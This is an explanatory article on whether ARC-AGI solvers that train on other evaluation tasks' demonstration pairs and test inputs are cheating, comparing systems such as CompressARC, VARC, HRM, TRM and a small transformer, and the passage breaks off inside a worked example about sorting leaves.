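# Using other ARC-AGI tasks at test time: cheating or legitimate generalisation?

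## What an ARC-AGI task contains, and which examples are in dispute

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a benchmark that tests AI systems on small puzzles drawn on coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for, so every task follows its own rule, and none requires language or knowledge beyond basics such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the benchmark and has run a yearly competition on it since 2024.

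While solving one ARC-AGI task, some systems also train on the benchmark's other tasks or retrieve from them, including the worked examples in the evaluation tasks they are scored on. The answers stay hidden throughout. Critics still call this training on the test, while defenders call it the learning that ARC-AGI requires. A third group thinks the practice is permissible but that the score then measures something else. Whether such a system has cheated or generalised legitimately depends on exactly which grids it used and what it used them for.

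### One task, worked through

An ARC-AGI task consists of demonstration pairs and test inputs. Each demonstration pair shows an input grid with its correct output grid, and every solver receives these pairs. The test inputs are grids without outputs, which the solver has to supply. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a task has at least two demonstration pairs, with a median of three, and one or more test inputs. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people usually view as colours and programs read as digits.

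Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration pair A       Demonstration pair B
input      output          input      output
0 3 0      0 0 0           0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0           5 0 8      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 3 0           0 0 0      5 0 8

Test input                 Test output (hidden)
4 0 0                      0 0 0
0 0 6                      0 0 0
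0 0 0                      4 0 6
```

In pair A one cell moves from the top row to the bottom row, so the rule might be to turn the grid upside down. Pair B excludes that rule, because flipping a three-row grid leaves the middle row where it was. Two other rules fit both pairs exactly. Either each coloured cell falls on its own until it reaches the floor, or the whole picture slides down in one piece until its lowest cell touches the floor. These rules give different results only on the test input, where the 4 starts higher than the 6. Separate falling puts the two cells side by side on the bottom row, while sliding in one piece keeps the 4 a row above the 6.

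The rules allow two attempts per test input. When announcing the second version of the benchmark, ARC Prize (2025) explained that some tasks are ambiguous by design and need two guesses, and that the second guess also guards against ambiguities and mistakes the designers missed. Results tables write the rule as "pass@2". A solver of the falling-cells task could submit one grid for each reading and get full credit. A submitted grid must match the hidden one in size and in every cell, so a grid with eight of nine cells correct gets no credit.

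### The datasets

| | Training tasks | Public evaluation | Semi-private evaluation | Private evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The training tasks teach the format and the basic concepts. ARC Prize compares them to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and the evaluation tasks to the algebra that follows. The ARC-AGI-2 announcement gives 1,000 training tasks, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists only the 400 imported from the first version. Researchers check their own systems on the public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download with the answers. The Foundation does not publish the other two sets. It calls one of them semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, from which they might leak. The private set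 is used only to test systems that run on the contest's own machines.

According to Chollet and Knoop's account of the 2024 competition, each entry ran on a single machine without internet access and had under 12 hours to work through all 100 private tasks. The dispute is possible because a program in that position has access to every task's demonstration pairs and test inputs at once, so it can learn from all of them together instead of treating each task separately.

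By late 2026, frontier language models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, reached within the contest's hardware limits by a language model that writes programs. The dispute therefore now matters mostly for what a score means and for much smaller and cheaper systems, which have little to draw on besides ARC itself.

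### Why the word "train" misleads

The benchmark has a set of training tasks, but its published data files also use the label "train" for the demonstration pairs inside every task, including evaluation tasks. Research papers use the word both ways too. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "training" for both the set of tasks its system learned from and the worked examples within the task the system is currently answering. So "the model trained on the training examples of the evaluation tasks" literally describes what some systems do, though to a newcomer it sounds like a contradiction or an admission of cheating.

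The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network that drew wide attention in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, its developers trained it on the demonstration pairs of the 400 public evaluation tasks, the training tasks and a related benchmark, but never on the evaluation tasks' test pairs. It is therefore correct to say either that HRM trained on the evaluation set or that it never trained on the test.

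The word "puzzle" is similarly ambiguous. HRM's developers use it for one input-output pair, while others in the field use it for a whole task. Solving an "unseen puzzle" could therefore mean applying a familiar rule to a new grid or working out a rule the system has never encountered, which are very different achievements.

### What a system may use

It is clearer to describe a system by its access level, meaning which parts of the benchmark it uses when it answers a given task (the target). The table starts with material that nobody objects to using and ends with material whose use nobody defends.

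| Material used | In the falling-cells example | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Solved training tasks | Any training task, answers included | Undisputed |
| The target's demonstration pairs | Pairs A and B | Undisputed |
| The target's test input | The unsolved grid with the 4 and the 6 | Reading it is undisputed; training on it is mildly disputed |
| Other evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs | Worked examples of other rules from the same evaluation set | Disputed |
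| Other evaluation tasks' test inputs | Unsolved grids from those other tasks | Disputed |
| Feedback or answers on other evaluation tasks | Leaderboard scores, or the correct outputs | Rejected on all sides |
| The target's own answer | The grid with 4 and 6 on the bottom row | Rejected on all sides |

Using solved training tasks is uncontroversial, since the Foundation publishes them for learning. The target task's demonstration pairs are the question itself, but systems may do more than read them. In test-time training, a system updates its model's weights during the test, using material that comes with the test. In the usual form, as Chollet and colleagues describe it, the system fine-tunes a pretrained language model on one task's demonstration pairs, augmented with rotated, reflected or recoloured copies, which produces a separate variant of the model for each task. By their count,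 at the end of 2024 no system that predicted grids directly with frozen weights scored above 11%, while the best prize-winning entry, which used test-time training, reached 53.5%. The organisers praised the technique and expected it to spread, so the dispute is not about changing weights during a test.

A solver has to read the target task's test input, but a system can also train on it, for instance by learning to predict the cells of the input grid, which doesn't require knowing the answer. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde did this with an early version of a small transformer, and some critics objected that it leaked information. He replied that the test inputs are legitimate to use because every solver gets them anyway, but he dropped the step from his next version, partly to reduce controversy.

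The serious disagreement begins with the demonstration pairs of other evaluation tasks. Suppose that the falling-cells task arrives in the same batch as a second task, in which loose cells at different heights drop separately onto a coloured shelf. A system that trains one network on both tasks might learn to favour separate falling, and so rank the right grid first for the 4 and the 6. It would have seen none of the answers that count towards its score, but the second task's demonstration pairs would have helped it do better than it could have done with the falling-cells task alone.

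How much other tasks can help depends on what the tasks share. Every task has its own rule, so a system cannot simply copy one across. But concepts do recur, as mvakde points out, and gravity, symmetry or containment could plausibly carry over from one evaluation task to another. He also believes the training tasks already contain every concept the evaluation tasks need. If so, the other evaluation tasks add practice and perhaps unfamiliar combinations of concepts, but no new concepts. Their test inputs help even less, because an unsolved grid can show what sorts of shapes and colours appear in the batch, but not directly how a task's rule changes them.

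Feedback on evaluation tasks counts as forbidden material, but the organisers have never eliminated it, because leaderboard scores are themselves feedback. By the end of 2024, four successive competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and reported about 10,000 scores to participants. Chollet and colleagues warned that each score could reveal a tiny amount of information about the hidden tasks. To limit this feedback for ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation uses the semi-private set for leaderboard scores during the contest and the private set for a single final score after it closes.

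The table's rows are not cumulative, so a system may use the examples in a later row without using those in an earlier one. CompressARC, a tiny network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no training tasks and learns only from the target task. The same grids can also belong in different rows, depending on which set is used for scoring. MindsAI, the team with the highest private-set score in the 2024 contest (55.5%), pretrained its model on the public evaluation set before fine-tuning it on each private task. For a score on the private set, the public evaluation tasks are simply additional training tasks, so using them was unobjectionable. If the team had reported the same model's score on the public set, the pretraining data could have included the answers.

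### Three meanings of "transduction"

People on every side of this argument use the word "transductive", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The oldest of the relevant meanings comes from statistics. In *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik describes a learner that has labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₗ, yₗ) and a particular set of unlabelled test cases x*₁, …, x*ₖ, and must find the best list of labels y*₁, …, y*ₖ for those cases. An inductive learner would first estimate a general function from x to y and then apply it to the test cases. A transductive learner may use the test cases while it learns, and it need not be right about any others. Vapnik prefers the transductive approach on the principle "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Estimating a whole function is harder than finding values at a few points, so someone who needs only those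 values should not begin with the function. In the invented task, if the 4 and the 6 had started on the same row, the output would have been the same whether they fell separately or slid as one piece, and a solver could have answered correctly without deciding which was the rule.

Following this advice can improve accuracy. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston built an algorithm that estimates values at the test points without first estimating a regression function, and argued that this can be more accurate than fitting a function and then evaluating it at those points. In an example from Vapnik, the task was to predict which molecules would bind to a target, using 1,909 labelled molecules for training and 634 more for testing. He used a support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. It scored 74.5% with the labelled molecules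 only, and 82.3% when it could also use the test molecules without their labels. The gain is real, but part of it may reflect an oddity of the data. About 2% of the labelled molecules were binders, compared with nearly 24% of the test molecules, and the unlabelled molecules could have contained some information about that difference.

In writing about ARC, "transduction" usually means predicting the output grid directly, without first writing down a rule. Li and colleagues precisely defined both transduction and its counterpart, "induction". An inductive model searches for a function f that turns each demonstration input into its output, then computes f(test input). In their system, f is a Python program. The model generates thousands of candidate programs, the system discards any that fail on the demonstration pairs, and one of the remaining programs produces the answer. A transductive model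 maps the demonstration pairs and the test input directly to a probability distribution over output grids.

A program can be checked against the demonstration pairs, but the search may not find one that passes. A program that passes can still be wrong. For example, one that slides the whole picture down would fit pairs A and B, and Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted every demonstration pair still got the test output wrong. Direct prediction always produces an answer, but that answer can't be checked in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used direct prediction when no program passed.

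Models that write programs and models that predict the output directly solved surprisingly different tasks, even though both kinds were trained from the same base network on the same synthetic problems. Each kind failed on most of the tasks that the other solved. The pattern held when the models were retrained from different random starting points, so luck does not explain it. Programs were better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is wider than it is tall. In the scaled-up version, programs solved 38% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, direct prediction with test-time training solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%.

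This second meaning does not concern whether a system uses other evaluation tasks. A system that predicts outputs directly can answer each task in isolation, and one that writes programs could still borrow from the rest of the batch. ARC Prize calls HRM "purely transductive" because HRM's rule stays implicit in its weights and is never written out as a program.

"Transductive" is also used more loosely, for almost any learning from the evaluation tasks. The online book *ARC-AGI and Small Models* applies the word to HRM and to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a still smaller network that builds on HRM, because both rely on learned identifiers for particular puzzles. This use of the word describes what the networks trained on, so it would still apply if they wrote programs.

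The support vector machine can be called transductive or inductive, depending on the definition. Li and colleagues list it as transductive because it classifies a new case by comparing that case directly with the training examples. Vapnik, who helped to invent the method, counts its 74.5% run as inductive because that run used no test molecules.

Whether Vapnik's definition of transductive learning covers the disputed practice depends on what counts as one case. If a case is a single grid, the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks are labelled, and learning from them is ordinary supervised learning. If a case is a whole task, the demonstration pairs and the test input are together the unlabelled x*, and the hidden test output is the only label. Joint test-time training, which trains one model on many evaluation tasks together, is then transductive learning much as Vapnik defined it,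 because the model learns from a batch of test cases in order to answer that batch. HRM fits this description closely, since ARC Prize found that it cannot be applied to a puzzle whose identifier was missing from its training.

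## How systems use other ARC tasks while being tested

Systems that train during the test differ in how much of the evaluation set can affect any one answer. HRM mixes all the evaluation tasks in one training run. Other systems keep the tasks separate, and the most minimal of them learns from a single task and no other data.

### One task alone

CompressARC has no earlier training and starts every task with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its network has 76,000 weights, whereas a large language model has billions. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports that CompressARC still solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks.

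The method works by compression. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. Liao and Gu imagine a program that must print every grid in a task and may print any grid in place of the missing answer. One such program stores all the grids cell by cell, which takes a lot of space and leaves the missing grid arbitrary. A program that contains the rule "coloured cells fall to the floor" can be shorter, because it stores only the inputs and computes the outputs from them. It also computes the missing output, so the shortest program has a good chance of printing the right answer.

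Nobody can search through all possible programs for the shortest, so Liao and Gu search with a neural network instead. The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid in the task. Training then makes 2,000 small corrections that reduce this sum:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term measures how much information is stored in z. It is zero when z is pure noise, and it rises as training shifts the mean μ and variance Σ of z to record facts about the task. The second term measures how much information is needed to correct the network's output wherever it gives the true colour a low probability. Recording a fact once and using it in every grid takes less information than recording each grid's details separately, so general rules make the sum smaller.

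In one task in the paper, light-blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network drew the lines correctly in the missing output. After 200 it filled the boxes with blobs of colour, and after 350 it coloured the side boxes correctly, though its output for the middle box was still uncertain. Liao and Gu examined the trained z and found that 14 of its 18 parts held no information. The other four recorded where the lines ran and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

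CompressARC trains on the target task's known grids, which include the test input as well as the demonstration pairs. It uses no material from other tasks, so its answers cannot depend on another evaluation task.

The network contains outside knowledge, because Liao and Gu designed its layers for ARC and used the training tasks to guide the design. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring a task makes no difference to the network by default, and some layers perform typical ARC operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. This design greatly affects performance, since an ordinary image network solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks when Liao and Gu trained it on one task's demonstration pairs at a time.

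### Preparing on other tasks, then adapting to one

A system can also learn general skills before the test and then adapt to each evaluation task separately. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama, Meta's family of language models. They first fine-tuned the model on synthetic tasks in the ARC format. During the test, they trained a separate adapter for each evaluation task. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

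To train an adapter on a task with only two or three demonstration pairs, Akyürek and colleagues made exercises by leaving out one pair at a time. For a task with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), the model sees every pair except pair j, followed by the input x_j, and is trained to produce y_j. The falling-cells task would give two exercises: predict the output of pair B after studying pair A, and the reverse. The researchers made many more by reordering the pairs and rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids, up to a cap of 250 per task.

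After this practice, the model receives all the demonstration pairs and the real test input. It answers several transformed versions of the task, and the system reverses the transformation on each answer, then chooses among the answers by a two-round vote. The first round keeps the three most common answers within each type of transformation, and the second picks the two most common overall. The next evaluation task starts from the same base model with a new adapter, so nothing carries over between tasks.

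The system can train on the target task's demonstration pairs but can only read its test input. However, Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's original training data could have included the published ARC tasks, since these are on the internet. Using separate adapters can't undo any such exposure.

They also tried sharing one adapter across all the evaluation tasks, and it did worse. They attribute this to ARC tasks all having the same format, which makes them hard to tell apart, so corrections that help with one task can undo those that help with another. Sharing an adapter did help on a set of language problems where each task had a different written instruction. A jointly trained network therefore benefits from a clear signal of which task it is working on.

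Vision ARC (VARC), which treats ARC as an image problem, uses such a signal but still adapts to each task separately. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues place each input grid on a larger canvas, at varying positions and scales, and train the main network, which has 18 million parameters, to turn it into the output image. The network receives only the input and a task embedding, a learned vector that identifies the task, without the demonstration pairs.

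Before the test, Hu and colleagues train the network on the demonstration pairs of the 400 training tasks, plus 1,000 extra pairs per task from a program that generates new examples of the same rules. Each training task gets its own embedding. For each evaluation task, they create a new embedding with random values and train it, together with the network, on that task's two to four demonstration pairs. They also train on flipped, rotated and recoloured versions of the task, each with its own embedding. This training takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor. The network then answers 510 differently placed and transformed versions of the test input, and they submit the two most common answers as the two attempts.

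Hu and colleagues reset VARC's network to its pre-test state before the next task. VARC has the same level of access during the test as the adapted language model, and it solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks. Hu and colleagues also built a joint version for comparison, but they warn that one can't generally assume several unseen tasks will arrive at once.

### One network for every task

HRM and TRM do make that assumption. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, train HRM from random weights in a single run on 960 tasks: the 400 training tasks, 160 tasks from the related benchmark ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks without their answers.

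Suppose that the falling-cells task is one of those 400 evaluation tasks. The pipeline begins by making up to 1,000 variants of it through rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of colour. Here is one variant, with the grids turned a quarter turn clockwise and colours 3 and 7 swapped:

```
Variant of pair A          Variant of the test input
input      output          input      output (hidden)
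0 0 0      0 0 0           0 0 4      4 0 0
0 0 7      7 0 0           0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0      0 0 0           0 6 0      6 0 0
```

In this variant, cells fall left instead of down, so it has a different rule and needs a different identifier. ARC Prize explains that HRM's identifier combines a code for the task with a code for the transformation. Pair A, pair B and the test input have the same identifier when they have been through the same transformation.

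Each identifier points to one row in a large table of embeddings. To make a prediction, HRM places that row's vector in front of the input grid and passes both to the network, without any demonstration pairs. For the variant of pair A, the network receives the vector for "falling cells, quarter turn, 3 and 7 swapped" and the grid with the 7 on the right, and must produce the grid with the 7 on the left.

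HRM does this in several passes. In each pass, two modules, one updating often and the other rarely, work on an internal state, from which the network reads out a draft of the whole output grid. The next pass starts from the state the last one left. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into TRM, which has a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, updates the working state six times for each update of the draft, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times. These changes cut the network from 27 million parameters to 7 million and raised the score on the public evaluation tasks from 40.3% to 44.6%. TRM uses the benchmark's tasks in the same way as HRM.

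During training, the system compares each draft with the correct output, then adjusts the network's weights and the table row for this identifier. In TRM, the learning rate for the rows is 100 times that for the network. Each row is adjusted using only one variant of one task, but the weights are adjusted using all 960 tasks, so training on one evaluation task can influence the answer to another.

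Wang and colleagues also list the evaluation tasks' test inputs among HRM's data. But HRM learns by comparing its output with a correct one, which these inputs lack. As the paper describes the training, HRM uses them only when it has to solve them. The disputed part of its access level is therefore the demonstration pairs of the other evaluation tasks.

At the end, HRM predicts an output for up to 1,000 variants of the test input, using the identifier of the matching variant from training for each. For the variant shown above, the system rotates the predicted grid 90 degrees anticlockwise and swaps 3 and 7 back. It also reverses the changes made in each of the other variants, then counts identical grids and submits the two most common.

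A research team can complete all this training in advance for the public evaluation set, because its demonstration pairs can be downloaded. For a hidden set, this training can start only when the tasks arrive. When ARC Prize ran HRM on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, training and answering formed one run of 9 hours and 16 minutes, so HRM did almost all of its learning during the test.

### Why the identifier must be in the training data

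A language model can read the demonstration pairs of an unfamiliar task in its prompt, but HRM and TRM get information about the rule only through the identifier's row in the table. An untrained row contains arbitrary numbers, so a network given one along with the grid with the 4 and the 6 has no information about whether cells should fall, change colour or disappear.

HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried supplying the demonstration pairs directly. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did much better on ARC's own small dataset.

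*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) shows that TRM depends completely on the identifiers. The experiment changed only the identifiers given to a trained model and kept the grids, weights and voting the same. The model solved 40% of the evaluation tasks with the correct identifiers, but none with a blank identifier or with random ones from other tasks.

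The evaluation tasks are separate from the official training tasks, but their identifiers were part of the training run. Roye-Azar and colleagues also say that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers, which can't be right if it means that the model had not seen the evaluation identifiers in training. In that case, the correct identifiers would have been as useless as the random ones.

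New tasks can be added to a trained network. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) takes this approach because TRM's full training requires about 32 times as much computation as the 2025 contest allowed. McGovern first trained TRM on 1,280 public tasks for about 48 hours. Inside the contest, he created new rows for the hidden tasks and continued training for 12,500 steps, using only those tasks' demonstration pairs. He had to update the network as well as the rows, since training the rows alone gave a score near zero in his trials. This is still joint training because the network trains on all the contest's tasks together, but most of its learning happens before the test.

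Using task identifiers requires a system to learn the row for the falling-cells task from that task's own demonstration pairs, which nobody objects to using. It doesn't require the other 399 evaluation tasks to be in the same run. VARC also relies on a learned embedding, but it trains each new one separately. ARC Prize suggested running HRM's pipeline on one evaluation task at a time, though it did not have time to try this. Training on all the tasks together is a design choice, and experiments can measure whether it raises the score.

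In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's two internal states with one and reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1. They kept TRM's data splits and augmentations, so they still trained jointly on the evaluation tasks.

### A small transformer in two versions

Joint training doesn't require a recursive network either. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil Vakde described a plain transformer, the standard architecture behind language models, with four layers and 28 million parameters. The first version, from December 2025, starts from random weights and trains in one run on the training tasks, ConceptARC and the evaluation tasks, without the evaluation tasks' answers. The run took two hours on one graphics processor and cost about $2, and the model solved 27.5% of the public evaluation tasks.

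He presents the single run as a departure from earlier systems, all of which, he says, except CompressARC, trained on the training tasks first and adapted to the evaluation tasks later. But Wang and colleagues had already trained HRM from scratch on both sets together. His system differs in its lower cost and in how it represents the tasks and grids.

The transformer reads a pair as one long sequence: a start symbol, the input grid cell by cell, a separator, the output grid and an end symbol. It learns to predict each symbol from those before it. Every symbol also has three coordinates. Two give the row and column, and the third is 1 for the input grid and 3 for the output grid. A cell that stays in place therefore has the same row and column in both grids, so the network can match the two copies without relying on the distance between them in the sequence, which changes with the size of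 the grid.

The other main choice is to use a single embedding for all the pairs in a task, whether augmented or not. HRM and TRM have a separate embedding for each augmented variant, which makes their embedding tables much larger. With 960 tasks, 1,000 variants and 512 numbers per row, TRM's table could hold nearly half a billion trainable numbers, in addition to the 7 million in its network. mvakde conservatively estimates the total at over 300 million, and argues that so much storage encourages memorisation.

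However, he mistakenly describes the embeddings in HRM and TRM as "per-pair". Jolicoeur-Martineau gives each task one embedding per augmentation, which the task's demonstration pairs and test inputs share. If each pair had its own embedding, training on the demonstration pairs would not update the test input's embedding, and the method could not work.

The first version also learned to predict the input grids, including the unsolved test inputs of all the evaluation tasks. The idea came to mvakde while he was solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks by hand. He would form a hypothesis from the demonstration pairs, then correct it as soon as he looked at the test input.

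The second version, which scored 44%, predicts only output grids. According to mvakde's list of changes, the training data went from "train" and "test" to "train" alone, which leaves only the demonstration pairs. He also doubled the number of layers, modernised several components, used far fewer augmentations and added a small embedding for grid orientation. A full run, including training, took an hour and a half and cost 67 cents.

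The first version, which scored 27.5%, trained on the test inputs of the target task and the other evaluation tasks. The second, which scored 44%, did not, although commentators sometimes confuse the two and object that it did. It still trains one network on the demonstration pairs of every evaluation task, so the main dispute applies to both versions. The second version's access is essentially the same as that of HRM and TRM.

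### Looking up solved tasks and saving programs

A system can use other tasks without changing any weights. In retrieval, it keeps a store of solved tasks and searches it for tasks similar to the new one. It adds these to a language model's prompt, next to the new task's demonstration pairs. For the falling-cells task, the search might return a training task in which blocks drop onto a shelf, along with its solution.

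Other systems save programs instead of examples. Eric Pang, who writes as ctpang, built one in which a language model writes programs to solve ARC tasks and draws on "learned concepts in an expanding library of programs". He took the idea of a growing library from DreamCoder, an earlier system that saves useful pieces of code as it solves problems. According to Context7's *ARC-AGI Program Synthesis System*, an automatically generated summary of Pang's code, the library starts empty and the programs are written in Python.

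Suppose such a system solves a task in which blocks drop onto a shelf, and saves a function that moves each coloured cell down until something stops it. When the system reaches the falling-cells task, the language model can adapt that function from the library instead of working out the falling rule from scratch, so it may find a correct program in fewer attempts.

The access level depends on when the library stops growing. If a developer builds it from training tasks and freezes it before the test, the system uses only solved training tasks and the target's own material, which nobody objects to. If the system keeps saving programs during the test, a program written for one evaluation task can help with the next. The library then carries information from other evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, much as the shared weights do in joint training. An "expanding library" could work either way,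 so you can't tell from the phrase alone whether one evaluation task affects another. The same distinction applies to a store of examples for retrieval.

A system can add programs to its library during the test without seeing the hidden answers. It can run each program on the task's demonstration pairs and save those that reproduce every output. Some saved programs will still be wrong, and reusing them may cause mistakes on later tasks.

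In joint training, any task can influence any other, but a growing library passes information only from earlier tasks to later ones. The first task in the batch therefore gets no help, and the same system could score differently if the tasks came in another order. A library is also easier to inspect than a jointly trained network. A researcher can see which saved program went into an answer, delete it and run the task again, whereas one task's influence on a network is spread across millions of weights.

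### The systems compared

| System | What it trains on before the test | What it uses during the test | Can one answer depend on another evaluation task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Nothing | Trains on the target's demonstration pairs and test input | No |
| Language model with one adapter per task | General text, then synthetic ARC-like tasks | Trains on the target's demonstration pairs; reads its test input | No |
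| VARC | Demonstration pairs of the training tasks, plus generated pairs | Trains on the target's demonstration pairs; reads its test input | No |
| HRM and TRM, original method | Nothing separately; one run covers all tasks | Trains on training tasks, ConceptARC and all evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs; reads the test inputs | Yes |
| TRM, adapted for the 2025 contest | Public ARC tasks and ConceptARC | Trains on all the contest tasks' demonstration pairs together; reads the test inputs | Yes |
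| Small transformer, first version (27.5%) | Nothing separately; one run covers all tasks | Trains on training tasks, ConceptARC and all evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs and test inputs | Yes |
| Small transformer, second version (44%) | Nothing separately; one run covers all tasks | Trains on training tasks and all evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs; reads the test inputs | Yes |
| Retrieval or program library, frozen before the test | Language model's own training; training tasks fill the store | Reads the target task and the fixed store | No |
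| Retrieval or program library that grows during the test | Language model's own training; the store may start empty | Reads the target task and whatever it has saved from earlier ones | Yes, on earlier tasks |

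## The view that this is training on the test

Researchers keep test material out of training because a system can score well on familiar material without being able to handle anything new. HRM, TRM and the small transformer seem to break that rule, because before they answer an evaluation task, they have trained on the demonstration pairs of every evaluation task, including that one. Some critics wrongly believe that these systems also trained on the hidden answers. Others accept that they didn't but still think the systems had an improper advantage.

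### How the charge arose

People used the phrase before HRM, and not always as an accusation. When the 2024 contest closed, Blopig's *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a post on an Oxford research group's blog, presented test-time training as an exception to the usual rule against training on the test set.

The accusation came in the summer of 2025, after Wang and colleagues released the HRM paper in June. They wrote that they started with "all input-output example pairs in the training and the evaluation sets", which a reader could easily take to include the test pairs as well as the demonstration pairs. A commenter on *i am worried about near term non llm ai developments*, a LessWrong forum post about new kinds of network, had been very impressed by HRM's results, but realised after browsing the code that the evaluation tasks were probably in the training data. Someone else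 called this a "gotcha". Another reader suspected that HRM recognised each test puzzle as a variant of one it had already seen, but then passed on a correction from Twitter that the developers had used only the demonstration pairs, so there was "no foul play". The first commenter agreed, but was still less impressed than before.

TRM, released in October 2025, used the evaluation tasks in the same way and drew the same suspicion. One online commenter, who had worked on related networks, had a gut feeling that evaluation material had leaked into both systems. They argued that a stray test example barely affects a large language model but has far more influence on a model built for a single challenge. Evaluation tasks do make up a large share of HRM's data, at 400 of its 960 tasks, or about 42%.

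In December 2025, mvakde announced the first version of his transformer and explained that the answer grids were hidden, "so there's no cheating". In a note attached to his announcement, readers on X called the use of the inputs "leakage" and "a universally recognized flaw of ML training". In September 2026, commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, raised many of the same objections to the second version, and he answered them.

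### The mistaken version

The charge is false if it means that these systems trained on the hidden test outputs. ARC Prize found no such leakage in HRM's training data. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set, whose answers its developers never had, compared with the 41% they claimed on the public set. ARC Prize considered this drop on the high side of normal, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. If HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, its score could have fallen to 10% or less. The small transformer is easier to check, because its code is public and anyone can delete the test outputs before running it.

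ARC Prize's own wording may have helped spread the mistake. Its summary attributed most of HRM's performance to "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". The blogger Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shortened this to "it mostly just memorized answers". But ARC Prize used "solutions" to mean rules rather than output grids. It compared HRM's training to writing a program, with the weights adjusted until they encode a procedure for the task. In the falling-cells task, HRM could learn from pairs A and B that coloured cells fall to the floor, but it would still have to apply that rule to the 4 and the 6 without ever having seen the correct output.

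### Practising on the exam paper

Students can gain an unfair advantage in an exam without seeing the answers. On Hacker News, a commenter called TZubiri recalled university classmates who did better by collecting and solving previous exams. The real exam was sometimes identical to an earlier one and sometimes slightly different. Nobody shared answers, and sharing them would hardly have helped in mathematics, where students prepare by solving the problems themselves. TZubiri concluded that it is naive to count only access to the answers as cheating.

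The comparison is, if anything, generous to joint test-time training. The students practised on old exam papers, whereas HRM is trained on the worked examples from the same tasks it is tested on.

mvakde, who posts on Hacker News as evilmathkid, agreed that the students had cheated, but said that this was because they had taken more time than the exam permits. His own model, he wrote, is "born during the exam" and learns everything before time runs out. He estimated that its training run would take only slightly longer on the contest's hardware than on his own, well within the 12-hour limit. TZubiri objected that bringing a textbook into an exam is also cheating. Not in an open-textbook exam, he replied, and ARC is one, at least for the training tasks.

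This answer works well for any run that starts when the hidden tasks arrive and finishes within the limit. HRM's run on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 met both conditions. Its ARC-AGI-2 run went over the limit, at 12 hours and 35 minutes, but ARC Prize still counted it as valid, noting that optional checkpoints had added about 50 minutes. The answer doesn't cover TRM's original score on the public set, because TRM's full training far exceeded what the contest allowed.

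The time limit also doesn't apply to the people who design the systems. The public evaluation tasks have been online for years, so a researcher can try many designs on them and keep whichever scores best, even if each model is trained from scratch at test time. This makes any score on the public set weaker evidence of generalisation, including scores from systems that handle every task separately. Testing on hidden tasks addresses this problem, and evilmathkid reports that his transformer does about as well as TRM on the private set.

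TZubiri still objected that putting a benchmark into the training data makes a model good at only that benchmark, "instead of being generally useful". These networks can indeed do nothing except ARC, but the same is true of CompressARC, which never uses another task. The objection is therefore to building specialists.

### What unlabelled inputs reveal

The readers who attached the note on X had a narrower objection to the first version, which was that it trained on test inputs. A collection of test inputs can help a system that never sees the answers.

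Suppose that someone has to sort ten leaves into two species by length. They have one labelled leaf of each species, 20 mm long for species A and 30 mm for species B. The ten unlabelled leaves measure:

```
21  22  23  24  26  27  31  32  33  34   (mm)
```

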